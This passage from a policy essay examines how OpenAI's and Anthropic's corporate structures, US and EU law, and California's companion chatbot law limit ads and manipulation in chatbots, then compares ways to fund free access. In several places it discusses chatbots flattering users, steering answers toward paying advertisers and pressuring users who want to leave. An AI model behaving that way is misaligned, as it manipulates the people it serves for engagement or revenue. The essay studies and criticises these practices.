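Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the purpose in the company's charter, and the interests of the people the company materially affects. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on how it has pursued its public benefit. *AI Governance*, by the investment firm Variant, notes that this report can stay private and that no outside body has to review it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a simple majority of shareholders can vote to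 turn the company into an ordinary corporation.

Delaware law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no personal conflict of interest, and make a decision that at least some sensible person would approve. This test is easy to meet, so courts rarely find that a board has failed it.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic sold shares at $83 in November 2026, and $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares at that price. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders would need 2%, worth roughly $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). A user whom ChatGPT had manipulated could not sue under this law, and neither could someone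 who had been priced out, even though the directors are supposed to consider both.

The legal form makes the clearest difference when someone wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that the directors' duty to shareholders gave them little choice but to sell, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests. Some listed companies, such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker, already use this form, but none is close to the size of OpenAI or Anthropic.

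### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI once had stricter rules. A nonprofit controlled the business, investors' returns were capped, and managers had to put safety ahead of profit, according to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026). When it reorganised in October 2025, OpenAI removed the cap and became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions about safety, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

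Before the change, Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the plan, objected that the new company's directors would no longer have to put the charitable mission first. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, partly met this objection by attaching conditions to their approval of the reorganisation, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. When directors make decisions about safety or security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general of major changes in its governance and, in California, to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

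Unlike the ordinary balancing duty, these conditions have a public enforcer, but they are narrow. OpenAI's directors must put the mission first on safety, but on advertising and prices they can weigh it against profit, like the directors of any other public benefit corporation. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appeared on LexBlog, that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". That seems fair in the case of ads, because a dangerous new model would get the committee's attention, while the ad business can grow one format and one permitted topic at a time.

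OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that the change matters little because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. But the Foundation may hesitate to use its powers against the company, because nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board and its wealth rises with the company's value.

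Using those powers could also backfire. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) studies companies that let self-appointed guardians of a mission overrule investors. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever faced boycotts and lost more than $20 billion in market value, then overruled the board and gave the partner permanent rights. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reversed the decision within days, after nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave.

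Fried and Reiter examine very few cases, and all of the failures were dramatic confrontations. Refusing to let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers would be a much smaller act. While ads bring in little of OpenAI's revenue, employees and investors would have little reason to revolt over it, so the Foundation would do better to set firm limits early.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic supplemented its legal form with a Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the company wanted to commit itself to safety while still making profits for investors. The trustees hold a special share that lets them elect a majority of the board, which *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts at four of seven directors. They chose directors gradually, and Ewan Kingston noted in an online discussion that their appointees became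 a majority only in April 2026.

The trustees' share pays no dividends and gives them no claim on profits, so unlike OpenAI's Foundation, they gain nothing when the company earns more. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four serving in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to make medicines affordable in poorer countries. The others are the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Shah's experience is unusually relevant to broad benefit, but the trustees can only elect and remove directors, not set prices or forbid ads.

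Other people can also limit the Trust. Gioino reported in June that a supermajority of investors could abolish it, a power Fried approved of because it would stop the trustees from going too far. The arrangements for the stock market listing gave insiders more power. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders now holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If that is right, Claude stays free of ads largely because the people who made the pledge still want to keep it.

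### Pressure from the stock market

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed an initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that the people who bought these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

Investors can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would hurt Anthropic because it pays employees partly in shares and may need to sell more of them to buy computing power. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, and that it kept roughly $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Anthropic has plenty of money for now, so pressure from investors would become serious only if growth disappointed them for some time.

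Founders' control does not guarantee that promises last, either. Zuckerberg held more than half the shareholder votes when Facebook listed its shares in May 2012, so investors could not have dismissed him for letting users vote on its policies, but Facebook ended the user votes seven months later.

A stock market listing does make some false statements riskier. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important to its value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can fine it. In 2019 Facebook paid the commission $100 million for telling investors that user data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. A listed company that falsely told investors that payment never affected its chatbot's answers could also be sued or fined. Any compensation would go to investors, though, and users would benefit only from the company's added reason to tell the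 truth.

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026. O'Brien reports that the company had not decided when to go ahead and thought some of its plans would be easier as a private company. Fried worries more about a listing than about the mission's new wording. If OpenAI's structure lowered the price investors would pay, Fried would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to relax the 2025 terms. Such a request would be a good indication of how much the structure restrains the company.

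### Three decisions a board might face

OpenAI's legal form protects directors who turn down revenue, but does not require them to do so. Suppose managers propose to let advertisers pay for labelled mentions inside ChatGPT's answers. They present research on users' trust and plan to spend some of the money on a better free plan. The directors would meet their duty under Delaware law whether they approved the proposal after a proper discussion or rejected it because it might corrupt the answers.

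A more flattering model might meet more resistance. If its tendency to agree with people could worsen delusions or suicidal thoughts, that is a safety question. OpenAI's directors must disregard profit on such questions, and the committee can block the release. OpenAI already tests new models for sycophancy and emotional reliance, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that these have nothing to do with safety. Milder flattery, such as taking a user's side in a quarrel with his sister, would probably remain a matter of product design.

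The third proposal is to close the free plan. This raises no obvious safety question, and directors could argue that the savings would pay for medical research that benefits everyone. A shareholder who thought this betrayed the mission would have to pay for a lawsuit that, if she won, would probably lower the value of her own shares. Some rich investors might sue on principle anyway, but users can hardly rely on them.

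### Laws that apply without a promise

Governments also limit what companies may do, whatever their missions. The table shows how the main laws apply to four things a chatbot company might do.

| Conduct | US ban on deceptive and unfair practices | EU law | California's companion chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a payment for a recommendation | Probably illegal | Illegal when it misleads consumers | No rule |
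| Aiming a labelled ad at a private fear | Hard to prove illegal | Requires consent to use the personal data | No rule |
| Making a chatbot flatter people so that they return | Illegal only in serious cases | Illegal only in serious cases | Some protection for minors and people in crisis |
| Charging more than most people can pay | Legal | Legal | Legal |

The US ban on deception makes a company's own promises enforceable. The FTC has to show that a statement or omission would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, but not that the company meant to mislead them. If OpenAI promised that payment did not influence ChatGPT's answers when it did, the case would be simple, provided someone could prove the influence. Hiding the payment would probably be illegal even without the promise, because the FTC treats an ad disguised as independent advice as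 deceptive.

The ban also limits how companies can change their rules. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, for renting out customers' details after promising not to. The company had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected. The case is relevant to the years of confidences that Zoë Hitzig calls an archive. OpenAI's 2025 policy ruled out sharing personal data for certain kinds of advertising, and its later policy allows some. If OpenAI did not get consent before sharing data gathered under the old policy, a regulator could make the same argument against it. Using old chats to choose ads inside ChatGPT would be harder to challenge, because the company had not clearly ruled it out.

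A California lawsuit shows that a company and its users can read the same promises differently. A user claims that OpenAI disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that she accepted terms under which information about her use, "including their prompts, may be disclosed to third parties". Yet an OpenAI help page says the company does not share conversations with its marketing partners. Both statements can be true, since a third party might be a firm that stores data for OpenAI, and OpenAI can argue that she consented to disclosure without admitting that it happened. Still, few people who had read only OpenAI's advertising principles would expect its terms to allow prompts to be disclosed. The FTC generally does not let a company correct a misleading headline in the small print.

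Deception law helps less when an ad is clearly labelled. If a woman who dreads having guests sees such an ad for an expensive caterer, she has not been told anything false. The FTC would have to call the practice unfair, which requires a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. A small loss to many people can count as substantial. But the FTC would also need to show that the ad system had exploited her fear, which would be difficult because she might simply have wanted good food.

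The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, as it did with Facebook, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. Many state attorneys general can seek penalties for a first deception under their own consumer laws, so OpenAI may have more to fear from them.

### Europe's higher and lower thresholds

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation. A regulator must show four things:

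- The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The rule applies even if the company didn't intend the harm. A related rule covers systems that exploit a weakness due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again if they distort behaviour and significant harm is likely. Breaking either rule can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Seven percent of the revenue OpenAI projected for 2026 is about $2.5 billion, or most of a year's ad income at the Cyber Monday pace.

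The harm requirement excludes most of the steering that researchers have measured. In the e-book experiments, the sponsored books were on average no worse than the others, so nobody suffered significant harm. The payday loans fit better, because a chatbot that steers a man behind on his rent to a ruinous loan exploits his economic situation, and he could lose his home. Neither rule covers the caterer's customer, since her fear of being shamed in front of guests is not a disability or an economic situation, and an overpriced dinner is not a significant harm. But harm can build up over time, so a chatbot that exploited her fear every week might eventually meet the harm requirement.

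Older European consumer law bans companies from presenting paid promotion as independent content and from taking money for a higher place in search results without clearly disclosing it. A regulator does not need to prove significant harm, so these rules are probably more useful than the AI Act when a service actively steers users without a label.

Privacy law protects people before an ad exists. In July 2023 the EU's highest court rejected Meta's justifications for showing personalised ads on its social network without users' consent. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate law for the largest platforms, because offering users only personalised ads or a paid subscription did not give them a real choice about consent.

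These rules appear to have changed what chatbot companies do. OpenAI asks Europeans, but not Americans, before it uses past chats to choose ads, and Meta at first left the European Union out of its policy of using chatbot conversations to target ads. Each company has the same mission and owners worldwide, so its mission and ownership can't explain why it treats Europeans differently. Companies sometimes delay European launches for other reasons, but the difference in consent closely matches the difference in law.

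### California's companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. A company must tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person. It must also publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. For users it knows are minors, it must suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content.

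Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Delaware's corporate law doesn't give users this power.

An earlier draft of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement, so the law does not prohibit a companion chatbot from responding to an adult's goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say. A general ban on encouraging use would have been hard to apply, since people also use a chatbot more when it is better. A narrower ban on pressuring people who have said they want to leave would avoid that difficulty.

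### What regulators have asked

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm to children and what they do with the information people reveal. The FTC issued the orders for a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The study could take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published a staff report in September 2024. Companies may replace a chatbot model several times in that time.

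The states moved closer to enforcement in June 2026. New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026). Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general had joined the investigation. Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026) quotes a list of topics that includes advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, older users and model sycophancy.

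The states' subpoena covers most of what outsiders have been unable to check. Internal documents could show whether OpenAI's managers knew that the flattering model of April 2025 brought people back more often, and what the company measured before it reported that ads had not reduced trust. They could also clear OpenAI of some suspicions. But a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the public may never see the documents unless the states sue or settle. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to respond constructively and pointed to its protections for minors.

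Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman earlier that month, alleging that they endangered children and deceived parents about ChatGPT's safety. The deception allegation rests on the same theory the FTC used against Facebook, that the company made a reassuring but false claim.

None of these laws or inquiries requires a company to offer AI at a price people can afford, so a company could comply with every rule on manipulation by closing its free plan. Many governments require telephone companies to serve poor or remote customers on reasonable terms, but chatbot companies have no equivalent duty.

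Stricter rules could make dropping the free plan more attractive. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a hundred users, a ban on using private conversations halved the monthly ad revenue from each free user to $1.50. The company would then earn $42.50 with the free plan and $90 without it. If it cared only about profit, it would drop the plan and stop serving the 95 people the rule was supposed to protect from exploitative ads.

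## Could wide access be paid for without manipulation?

If limits on exploitative ads make a free plan unprofitable, the money to keep it open has to come from elsewhere. Of the three proposals Zoë Hitzig makes in the essay that DT Next reprinted, only a surcharge on business customers would raise money. The other two, an independent board and a data trust, would limit what a company does with people's conversations, but someone would still have to pay for the computing.

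### A surcharge on business customers

Hitzig gives the example of a property website that uses AI to write listings and valuation reports, work its employees once did. She would charge such businesses extra and spend the money on free or cheap access for everyone else. The rate follows from a simple formula:

surcharge rate = free users × yearly serving cost per user ÷ business revenue

Suppose a company has 1 billion free users who each cost $12 a year to serve, and sells businesses $40 billion of AI services a year. Free access costs $12 billion, so covering it takes a 30% surcharge on business sales, and a business with a $100,000 bill pays $130,000. If the cost of serving free users halved, the surcharge would be 15%. Replacing only ChatGPT's ad revenue, about $3 billion a year at the Cyber Monday pace, would require a 7.5% surcharge.

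The formula assumes that businesses buy as much as before. If the 30% surcharge led them to cut their purchases to $32 billion, it would raise only $9.6 billion. The company would then need a rate of 37.5%, which would drive away more customers.

Hitzig's precedent, the American Universal Service Fund, has a similar problem. Phone companies pay a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls into the fund, which spends about $8 billion a year on rural networks and on discounts for schools, health centres and poor households. According to USAC's *Contribution Factors*, the rate rose from 29.0% in spring 2023 to 38.8% in summer 2026. Neenan (2026) reports in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* that it will reach 48.3% in January 2027.

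The rate has risen partly because the revenue it applies to has shrunk, not only because of higher spending. Figures in TLP's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q1 Contribution Factor* (2025) and *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026) imply that the fund had to raise about $2.06 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $2.00 billion in the third. The rate still rose from 37.6% to 38.8% because the revenue had shrunk by 5%. That revenue has fallen by more than 47% since late 2015, according to an article reposted on longform.social, as people have moved from phone calls to internet services that don't pay into the fund. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wants to make large technology companies contribute.

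An AI surcharge would start in a better position because business spending on AI is growing. But its base could shrink in the same way if businesses ran open-weight models on their own computers to avoid it.

The phone fund's history also shows why one company could hardly pay for wide access alone. While AT&T was a regulated monopoly, the FCC relied partly on subsidies hidden in AT&T's prices, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Consumers’ Research v. FCC* (2026). A monopoly can overcharge some customers to serve others cheaply because no competitor can undercut it. When Congress opened the market to competition in 1996, it replaced the hidden subsidies with explicit payments from all carriers.

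An AI company that added 30% to its business prices would have no such protection. Anthropic and Google could offer OpenAI's customers similar services without the surcharge. If a quarter of the $40 billion in sales went to rivals, the surcharge would have to rise to 40% to raise the same amount, and more customers would leave. A company with unusually high profits could support a free plan for a while without a visible surcharge, but its users would depend on those profits lasting.

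Legislators could avoid this by making every company that sells AI to businesses pay the same rate. They would need to draft the law carefully, because in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the FCC lacked the authority to create the company that has administered the phone fund since 1997. Lide and Stokes (2026) explain in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* that the ruling directly affects only one quarter's rate, but that its reasoning threatens the whole arrangement.

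R Street's *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake* argues that ads shift the cost of AI from consumers to businesses that want to reach them, and that discouraging ads would make paywalls higher. A surcharge would also shift the cost to businesses, but to those that buy AI services rather than to advertisers. Consumers would probably pay some of it indirectly, as phone customers do when carriers add the fund's charge to their bills.

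The surcharge alone would not stop manipulation either, because a company could take the money and still sell ads. The fund could pay only for plans without ads. Paying for each message would reward companies for prolonging conversations. A flat yearly sum for each user would avoid that, though companies would still want people to keep coming back, and they would be tempted to offer the cheapest model they could. An AI law could limit this by raising the minimum quality of free plans as technology advances, just as the FCC updates the "evolving level" of service that the phone law defines as universal service.

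A national surcharge would do little for poorer countries, though. If a country had 50 million free users and each cost $12 a year to serve, it would need $600 million a year. If its businesses spent $500 million a year on AI, the surcharge would have to be 120%. Free users there would depend on richer countries letting some of their surcharge money go abroad.

### A board with power over data

Hitzig would also accept ads if a board with binding powers oversaw them. The board would include independent experts and representatives of the people whose data is at stake, and it would decide which conversations the company could use for targeted ads, which policy changes counted as material and what the company had to tell users. CIPPIC gives a reason for such oversight when it calls OpenAI's promise of answer independence a marketing pitch, "not an obligation". That is slightly overstated, since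 consumer law can punish a false promise, but OpenAI is free to stop making it.

Meta's Oversight Board, one of Hitzig's two precedents, began hearing cases in 2020. Its outside experts can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta has committed to obey unless that would break the law. Their recommendations on Meta's general policies are not binding, and they have no say over how Meta uses data to target ads. In January 2025, Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained that Meta had acted hastily but could not reverse the changes.

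A similar board for ChatGPT might rule that a lender's ad should not have appeared below one person's conversation, but OpenAI could still allow such ads for everyone else. Hitzig's board would need power over the general rules and its own access to company records. In 2021 the Oversight Board said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that spared prominent users from ordinary enforcement.

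German law, her other precedent, goes further. A company with more than 2,000 employees in Germany must give workers half the seats on its supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives. But the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who can break ties, so workers cannot outvote united shareholders. Worker representatives do not guarantee close scrutiny either. Those at Volkswagen did not prevent the cheating on diesel emissions tests that came to light in 2015.

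Companies might fear that such a board would scare off investors. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested a similar fear, that putting workers on company boards discourages investment. After a 1994 reform, some new German companies no longer had to give workers a third of the board seats. Older companies that still had to do so invested more in equipment and buildings than the exempt ones, but shared no more of their profits with workers through wages.

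Users would be harder to represent than workers, who know some of their colleagues and often have a union to organise elections. ChatGPT has more than a billion users in many countries, and Facebook's votes showed how few people take part in such elections. A better method might be to select a few hundred users at random, pay them for their time and let them question the company's staff, as some governments do with citizens' assemblies. They might not always vote for stricter rules, since some would reasonably accept more ads in return for a better free plan.

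The board would also need to know when ads were influencing answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) defines commercial influence as how much a commercial intervention changes the chance that the system recommends a product. Outsiders can only estimate this by comparing accounts with and without ads, but a company could measure it directly, and a board could require the company to publish the results.

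Subtler influence is harder to measure. Qiu and Mei distinguish naming a product from framing information, redirecting what people do and shaping their preferences over time. A chatbot might describe renting as a waste of money without naming a lender, and more of its users might later take out mortgages. A board could control what information the ad system receives more easily than it could measure this kind of influence. For example, if the board kept users' old chats out of the system, nobody would have to prove that the system had exploited them.

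Companies sometimes overrule independent boards set up to protect a mission, as Unilever did with Ben & Jerry's. A law could make that harder by barring the ad system from using each kind of data until the board approved it. The company would then gain nothing by underfunding the board or delaying its meetings.

### A trust for conversations

Hitzig's remaining proposal is to put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. She cites MIDATA, a nonprofit Swiss cooperative founded in 2015 that stores health data. People deposit copies of their records in encrypted accounts, and researchers submit proposals to an ethics committee to use them. If the committee approves a study, each account holder decides whether to release their data for it. In one project listed in MIDATA's *Research & Partners*, patients recorded their weight and fitness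 at home after gastric bypass surgery and shared the data with a hospital in Bern.

Account holders can also become members, who elect the cooperative's board and decide its rules at a general assembly. Only people who live in Switzerland can become members, according to MIDATA's *Become a member*.

The cooperative is tiny compared with ChatGPT. MIDATA's description of itself gives no number of members or accounts, but by July 2018 about 8,100 people, roughly one Swiss resident in a thousand, had registered for its pollen allergy app, which required a MIDATA account. ChatGPT now has about 150,000 times that many weekly users. MIDATA has added other apps since 2018, so it probably has more accounts today.

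Other data cooperatives have also struggled to grow. *From Theory to Action* (Nicole, 2025) summarises the views of 16 experts, who considered data cooperatives very promising but rare and often small. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) identifies coordination, scale and keeping members engaged as continuing problems.

Chat logs would be harder to manage this way than health records. Much of MIDATA's data is in standard medical codes, so a patient can share her pollen symptoms and keep everything else private. A single conversation with a chatbot might cover a recipe, the user's divorce and her debts. Software would have to work out which passages were private, and it would make mistakes.

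Chats also reveal a great deal about other people. If a man asks how to help his sister stop drinking, the chat includes information about her health that she hasn't agreed to share. In *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy*, Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025) call this the "shared-blanket" problem and argue that individual consent is often inadequate to address it. Genetic records raise the same problem for relatives, but chat logs can also expose friends, colleagues and former partners.

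An ad system could also ask for someone's data in every conversation, whereas a medical study might ask only once. People wouldn't answer requests that often, and they have little reason to agree to them. MIDATA compares its work to blood donation and says cooperatives like it work best without financial incentives. Many patients will help researchers for nothing, but few people would share their private fears to help a caterer advertise.

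The chatbot company would still have the original conversations, because it has to process them to answer. A trust that held only copies would not protect users unless a law or contract stopped the company from using the originals for ads.

A large trust could create new dangers. Open Future's *A closer look at data intermediaries and the risk of platformization* warns that European policy on data sharing still relies on central intermediaries that work like platforms. A trust with the chats of 100 million people would attract hackers. If it depended on fees from advertisers, it would also have a reason to approve their requests.

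A more modest version would avoid some of these problems by giving the trust control of only the ad system's profile of each user. Members could set standing instructions, for example to allow ads based on hobbies but never on family or money, and the trust could check that the company followed them. The trust could also bargain for all its members at once, which would give them far more influence than any one person has by changing a privacy setting, but none of this would pay for free access.

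### Ads matched only to the current conversation

Under a simpler limit, the ad system could use the current conversation but nothing from earlier ones. OpenAI already offers something close to this to Europeans who refuse personalised ads. This limit would keep most of the "archive of human candor" away from advertising without requiring a trust or a board.

The loss of revenue is uncertain. On ordinary websites, Google estimated in 2019 that publishers earned 52% less on average when it disabled tracking cookies. Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti found the same year that cookies raised a publisher's ad revenue by only about 4%. If ChatGPT's ads bring in $2.50 per user a year, the loss would be roughly 10 cents to $1.30. The lower figure seems more likely for shopping questions, because someone who asks for a laptop under $800 has already told the advertiser most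 of what it needs to know.

Even a single conversation can reveal a lot. A woman planning a party might say she fears her guests will pity her, then ask about caterers a few messages later. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a chatbot can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. A stricter rule could match ads only to the latest question, and only if it was plainly about buying something, but the company would still earn more when people used the chatbot more.

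### Public models and public contracts

Rahman (2025) objects in *Is Another AI Possible* that a few corporations largely control AI, with very little public oversight. Governments can respond by paying for their own models. In September 2025, two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. They published the model, its training data and its methods, so outsiders can look for commercial bias in a way they cannot with ChatGPT.

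Apertus is weaker than the best commercial models, and someone still has to pay to run it. At $12 per person a year, a basic chatbot for Switzerland's 9 million residents would cost $108 million, about 0.1% of federal spending. The same service for Uganda's roughly 50 million people would cost $600 million, more than 1% of national income.

A public chatbot has no shareholders, but a government could be tempted to use it for political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that such persuasion could work. The chatbot would therefore need the kind of protection from ministers that good public broadcasters have.

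Governments and universities can also buy access from existing companies. California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT for more than 500,000 students and staff. That is less than $2 a month per person, compared with $20 for an individual Plus subscription. Estonia began a national programme in September 2025 to give AI tools to upper-secondary students, starting with about 20,000.

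Large buyers can insist on a service without ads and on limits to how the company uses students' data. These deals are among the most practical ways to widen access, but they don't cover people outside the chosen group, and students may lose the service when they graduate. The company also gains users who have learnt to work with its product, which may be partly why the price is so low.

### A share of computing for everyone

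In a 2024 podcast interview, Sam Altman suggested that everyone might one day get a share of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model, an idea he called "universal basic compute". People could use their share, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

If people could sell their shares, many poor people probably would. For someone who lives on $1,000 a year, $100 in cash may be worth far more than $100 of computing. Selling could be good for her, but the plan would then be more a cash payment than a way to widen access to AI. If she could not sell, she would have access but less freedom to decide what she needed.

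Altman did not explain who would pay. OpenAI later proposed a Public Wealth Fund to share the gains from AI, but Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI’s New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* calls its mechanisms vague. The article also objects that OpenAI mentions schools, libraries and underserved communities that lack access, yet asks governments to speed up AI energy projects, whose costs often fall on those communities.

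### How the options compare

The scores below are rough judgements, and a government or company could combine several of the options. For example, a surcharge would work well with a board because it would replace some of the ad revenue lost under the board's rules.

| Option | Access for people who pay little or nothing | Less incentive to manipulate | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge on all AI companies' business sales | High: pays for free plans, at least in rich countries | Medium: reduces the need for ads, but removes them only if the law makes that a condition | Medium: the phone fund shows it can work, but it needs a new law |
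| Surcharge by one company | Medium: lasts only while business customers stay | Medium: reduces that company's need for ads | Low: rivals can undercut it |
| Ads under a binding board | Medium: keeps the free plan, but may reduce the money for it | Medium: limits the use of private data, but more use still brings more revenue | Medium: a company could start now, but secure powers need a law |
| Data trust or cooperative | Low: raises no money for free plans | Medium: keeps confidences out of ads if the company cannot use its own copies | Low: existing cooperatives are small, and chats are hard to separate |
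| Ads matched only to the current conversation | Medium: probably keeps much of the ad revenue | Low to medium: protects old chats, but not what people reveal in the current one | High: OpenAI already offers something similar in Europe |
| Publicly funded model | Medium: open to everyone where a government pays to run it, but weaker than the best models | High: needs no ads or profit, though political pressure remains | Medium: Switzerland has built one, but poor countries would struggle to pay |
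| National or university deals | Medium: good service, but only for the chosen group | Medium to high: the contract can ban ads, but the company still wants future subscribers | High: several already exist |
| A share of computing for everyone | Medium: universal in principle, but many poor people might sell their share | Medium: gives companies another source of income, but they would still compete for users' attention | Low: has no agreed source of money |
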